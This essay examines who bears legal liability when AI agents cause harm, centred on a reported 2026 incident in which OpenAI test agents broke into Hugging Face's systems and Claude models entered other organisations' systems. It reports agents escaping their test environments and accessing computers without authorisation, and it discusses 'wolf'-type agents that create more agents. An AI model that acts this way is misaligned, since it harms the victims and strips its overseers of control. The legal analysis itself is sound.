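Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. When the company published this on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI identified them as its own a few days later. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that an error had left some test environments connected to the internet, which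 had allowed its Claude models to enter the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed.

At first sight, the case looks like a simple crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment that included a confession.

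Under American law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits for its benefit while doing his job. An OpenAI employee who broke into another company's computers would know that he had no permission, and the law could attribute his guilt to OpenAI. The agents are not employees or legal persons, so they have no guilt to attribute to the company.

### Whose intent

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Derek Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face or suggested it. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that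 he would not consider a charge under the law as it stands.

Prosecutors might try to judge the agents' conduct by whether a human who took the same actions would have broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* examines this approach. Judges and jurors may struggle to imagine a human equivalent, because agents can do things that no human could. Hugging Face counted about 17,000 actions in under two days. Even if a human in the agents' position would clearly be guilty, that would not establish what anyone at OpenAI knew.

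One part of the hacking law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could use this provision. They argue that running a highly capable hacking system with its safeguards off and a link to the outside could be reckless disregard of a known risk.

That may well be reckless, but in this part of the law recklessness concerns only the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Cohen and colleagues cite the case of Robert Morris, the programmer who released a worm onto the early internet. An appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991 although he had not meant to cause damage, but he had written the worm to enter other people's computers. Their other precedent is a lawsuit against Porsche over an update that damaged a car's system, which Porsche had sent on purpose. Both defendants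 meant to gain access but not to cause damage, whereas OpenAI appears to have meant to do neither.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. After several incidents, he thinks, another would be "at a minimum knowing".

This is persuasive about foresight, which negligence requires, but less persuasive about knowledge in a criminal court. A bus company knows that some of its buses will crash this year, but it does not knowingly cause each crash. Evidence that people at OpenAI saw the agents misbehaving and let them continue would be much stronger. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, makes that accusation in a lawsuit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, it alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents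 were out of control. Prosecutors can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if someone believed that a crime was very likely and took steps to avoid finding out.

Congress could change what prosecutors have to prove. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

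The "should have known" standard for developers is close to negligence. It would reach the people who decide what safeguards a test needs, who are best able to prevent a break-in. But Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and "should have known" is a low standard for that. An executive whose engineers made an honest mistake might be punished to satisfy public anger, as Danaher feared. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the standard for damages and fines but requiring actual knowledge of the danger for prison.

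Ohm proposed strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to argue about intent, but the rule might not cover the Hugging Face incident, where the agents took data and hurt nobody.

### Lawsuits that do not need a crime

LASST sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026. It relies on a state hacking law that covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny explains that LASST uses AB 316 to answer the expected argument that the agents, rather than OpenAI, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

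AB 316 stops OpenAI from defending itself by saying the agents acted autonomously, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's, so the court may have to decide whether LASST can rely on the law at all.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This use of "knowingly" is more promising because it refers to OpenAI's own decisions. Engineers can know that they have reduced the safeguards on a test without knowing what the agents will do next.

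Both suits aim mainly to change OpenAI's conduct rather than to win compensation. LASST wants a court order that bars OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and the state wants to force the company to change its practices, as Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports. An order about future tests would enforce active responsibility, while damages would only pay for the last failure.

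OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the state was targeting something that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). American courts have long been wary of this kind of reply. In 1932 a federal appeal court held the owners of two tugs liable for losing their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive weather reports. Few tugs did at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every lab's agents sometimes escape, that is also evidence that each lab should expect its own agents to escape.

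If Hugging Face itself wanted compensation, negligence would probably be its best route. Product liability would be a poor fit, since the agents were part of an internal test and OpenAI had not sold them to anyone. The European directive would not help either, because it protects individuals and covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service. A civil claim under the federal hacking law would require a violation of that law, which would raise the problem of intent again. In a negligence case, a court could ask whether a reasonable company would have run this test with these safeguards, this internet connection and so little monitoring, without deciding what the agents intended. Hugging Face would still have to show losses of a kind that the court will compensate.

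Evidence would matter a great deal. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the two companies' first accounts of how the agents got in differed materially. OpenAI brought in outside experts to check its findings and asked METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to assess how the models had behaved. A victim with incomplete logs and fewer resources than Hugging Face might never have been able to show what happened or whose agents did it.

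### Whether the right party pays

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents. That party may not be the one that caused the harm most directly or deserves the most blame. Three ways of dividing the cost of AI's mistakes differ greatly in how well they meet this standard.

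Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility well. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. A company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how the car drives. While the system is driving, prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driver's seat with offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. She still has to insure the car, and she must take over if it signals her to with enough notice.

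The company wrote the software and can correct it, while the person in the seat may be reading a newspaper, as the car is designed to allow. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. Under an earlier law from 2018, the car's insurer compensates an injured person first, so the victim doesn't have to wait while companies argue about whose code failed. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was liable, including the manufacturer.

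Under the Act, a car may kill someone without anybody being guilty of dangerous driving. But a company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or hides what it knows, and senior managers can be guilty too. Criminal blame therefore depends on whether people told the truth, which is something they control and understand. The Act would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, because its protection covers only vehicles that have passed the authorisation test, and Uber's car in Tempe was an experimental vehicle that needed a person to watch the road. Safety drivers in experimental cars could still become moral crumple zones.

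Contracts can instead put losses on the customer. ActuIA reports that in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses resulting from giving their login details to an AI agent. Suppose a customer shares her password with an agent so it can buy a washing machine, and it sends £600 to a fake shop. She could have refused to share the password, so the rule gives her a reason to be careful about which agents she trusts. JPMorgan did not choose the agent and may be unable to tell its payments from hers.

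Once she has chosen an agent, however, she can do little to stop a fake shop from fooling it. The agent's developer can train it to recognise fraud, and the bank can hold an unusual payment until she confirms it. If she bears all the losses, both have less reason to do so. A fairer rule might leave her with the loss if she ignored a clear warning, and otherwise divide it between the developer and the bank according to which safeguard failed. Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility when an agent from its partnership with OpenAI buys something the customer didn't want, and doubts that anyone would trust the system if it won't.

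A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) would give agents that act for consumers duties similar to a trustee's. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense or act against her instructions. It would have to act with the care of a sensible person in the same position and keep records that she could see. Under rules like these, the customer who lost £600 could judge the agent's purchase against a standard, but she could recover the money only if a company had to pay when the agent failed to meet it.

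### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard have proposed a scheme based on medieval English animal law. The scheme sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether they have an owner who can answer for them, according to Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026).

| Class | Risk and ownership | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
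| Pomeranian | Low risk, owned | A New York City chatbot that advised businesses | The owner, who corrects mistakes and compensates victims |
| Pit bull | High risk, owned | A system that ranks emergency patients or drives a car | The hospital or manufacturer, under closer regulation |
| Fox | Low risk, unowned | An open model that thousands of developers have modified | Usually nobody, unless the creator was malicious or extremely careless |
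| Wolf | High risk, unowned | A network of agents that earns money and creates more agents | Possibly nobody under existing law |

The New York chatbot shows why the software's owner should pay for its mistakes in the first class of cases. It wrongly told businesses that they could take a share of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. The city hadn't written those answers, but it could have tested the chatbot before launching it. A café owner who used it because she couldn't afford a lawyer had no good way to catch its mistakes.

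The scheme works less well for pit bulls. A dog's owner usually trains and handles it, but a hospital that uses an AI system to rank emergency patients controls only when to rely on it. The hospital cannot retrain the model, and the developer does not know how crowded the waiting room is. If the law treated only the hospital as the owner, the developer would have too little reason to fix the model. Köhler's guard-dog comparison deals with this better because he gives the trainer and the handler separate duties. Carolina Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, thinks the law's remaining gaps concern model developers most of all.

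When a free model does little harm, it may be acceptable to leave the loss with the person who suffers it. A programmer who gets bad advice from the model can check it or use another. But a modified model can become more dangerous without anyone announcing it, so someone would have to decide when a model has become too dangerous for this approach.

If an AI system has no owner, there may be nobody left to pay by the time it causes harm. Medieval communities had a similar problem with wolves, which they killed because there was no owner to sue. For AI systems, the law has to act earlier, for example by requiring developers to insure powerful agents before releasing them. Making the agent a legal person would help only if it had money of its own.

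Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents were closer to escaped pit bulls. Although they surprised OpenAI, the company had built them, started them and set their test. The difference matters because a developer should not be able to end its liability by losing control. Under the Animals Act 1971, English law already treats a keeper whose animal escapes as its keeper until somebody else takes it on.
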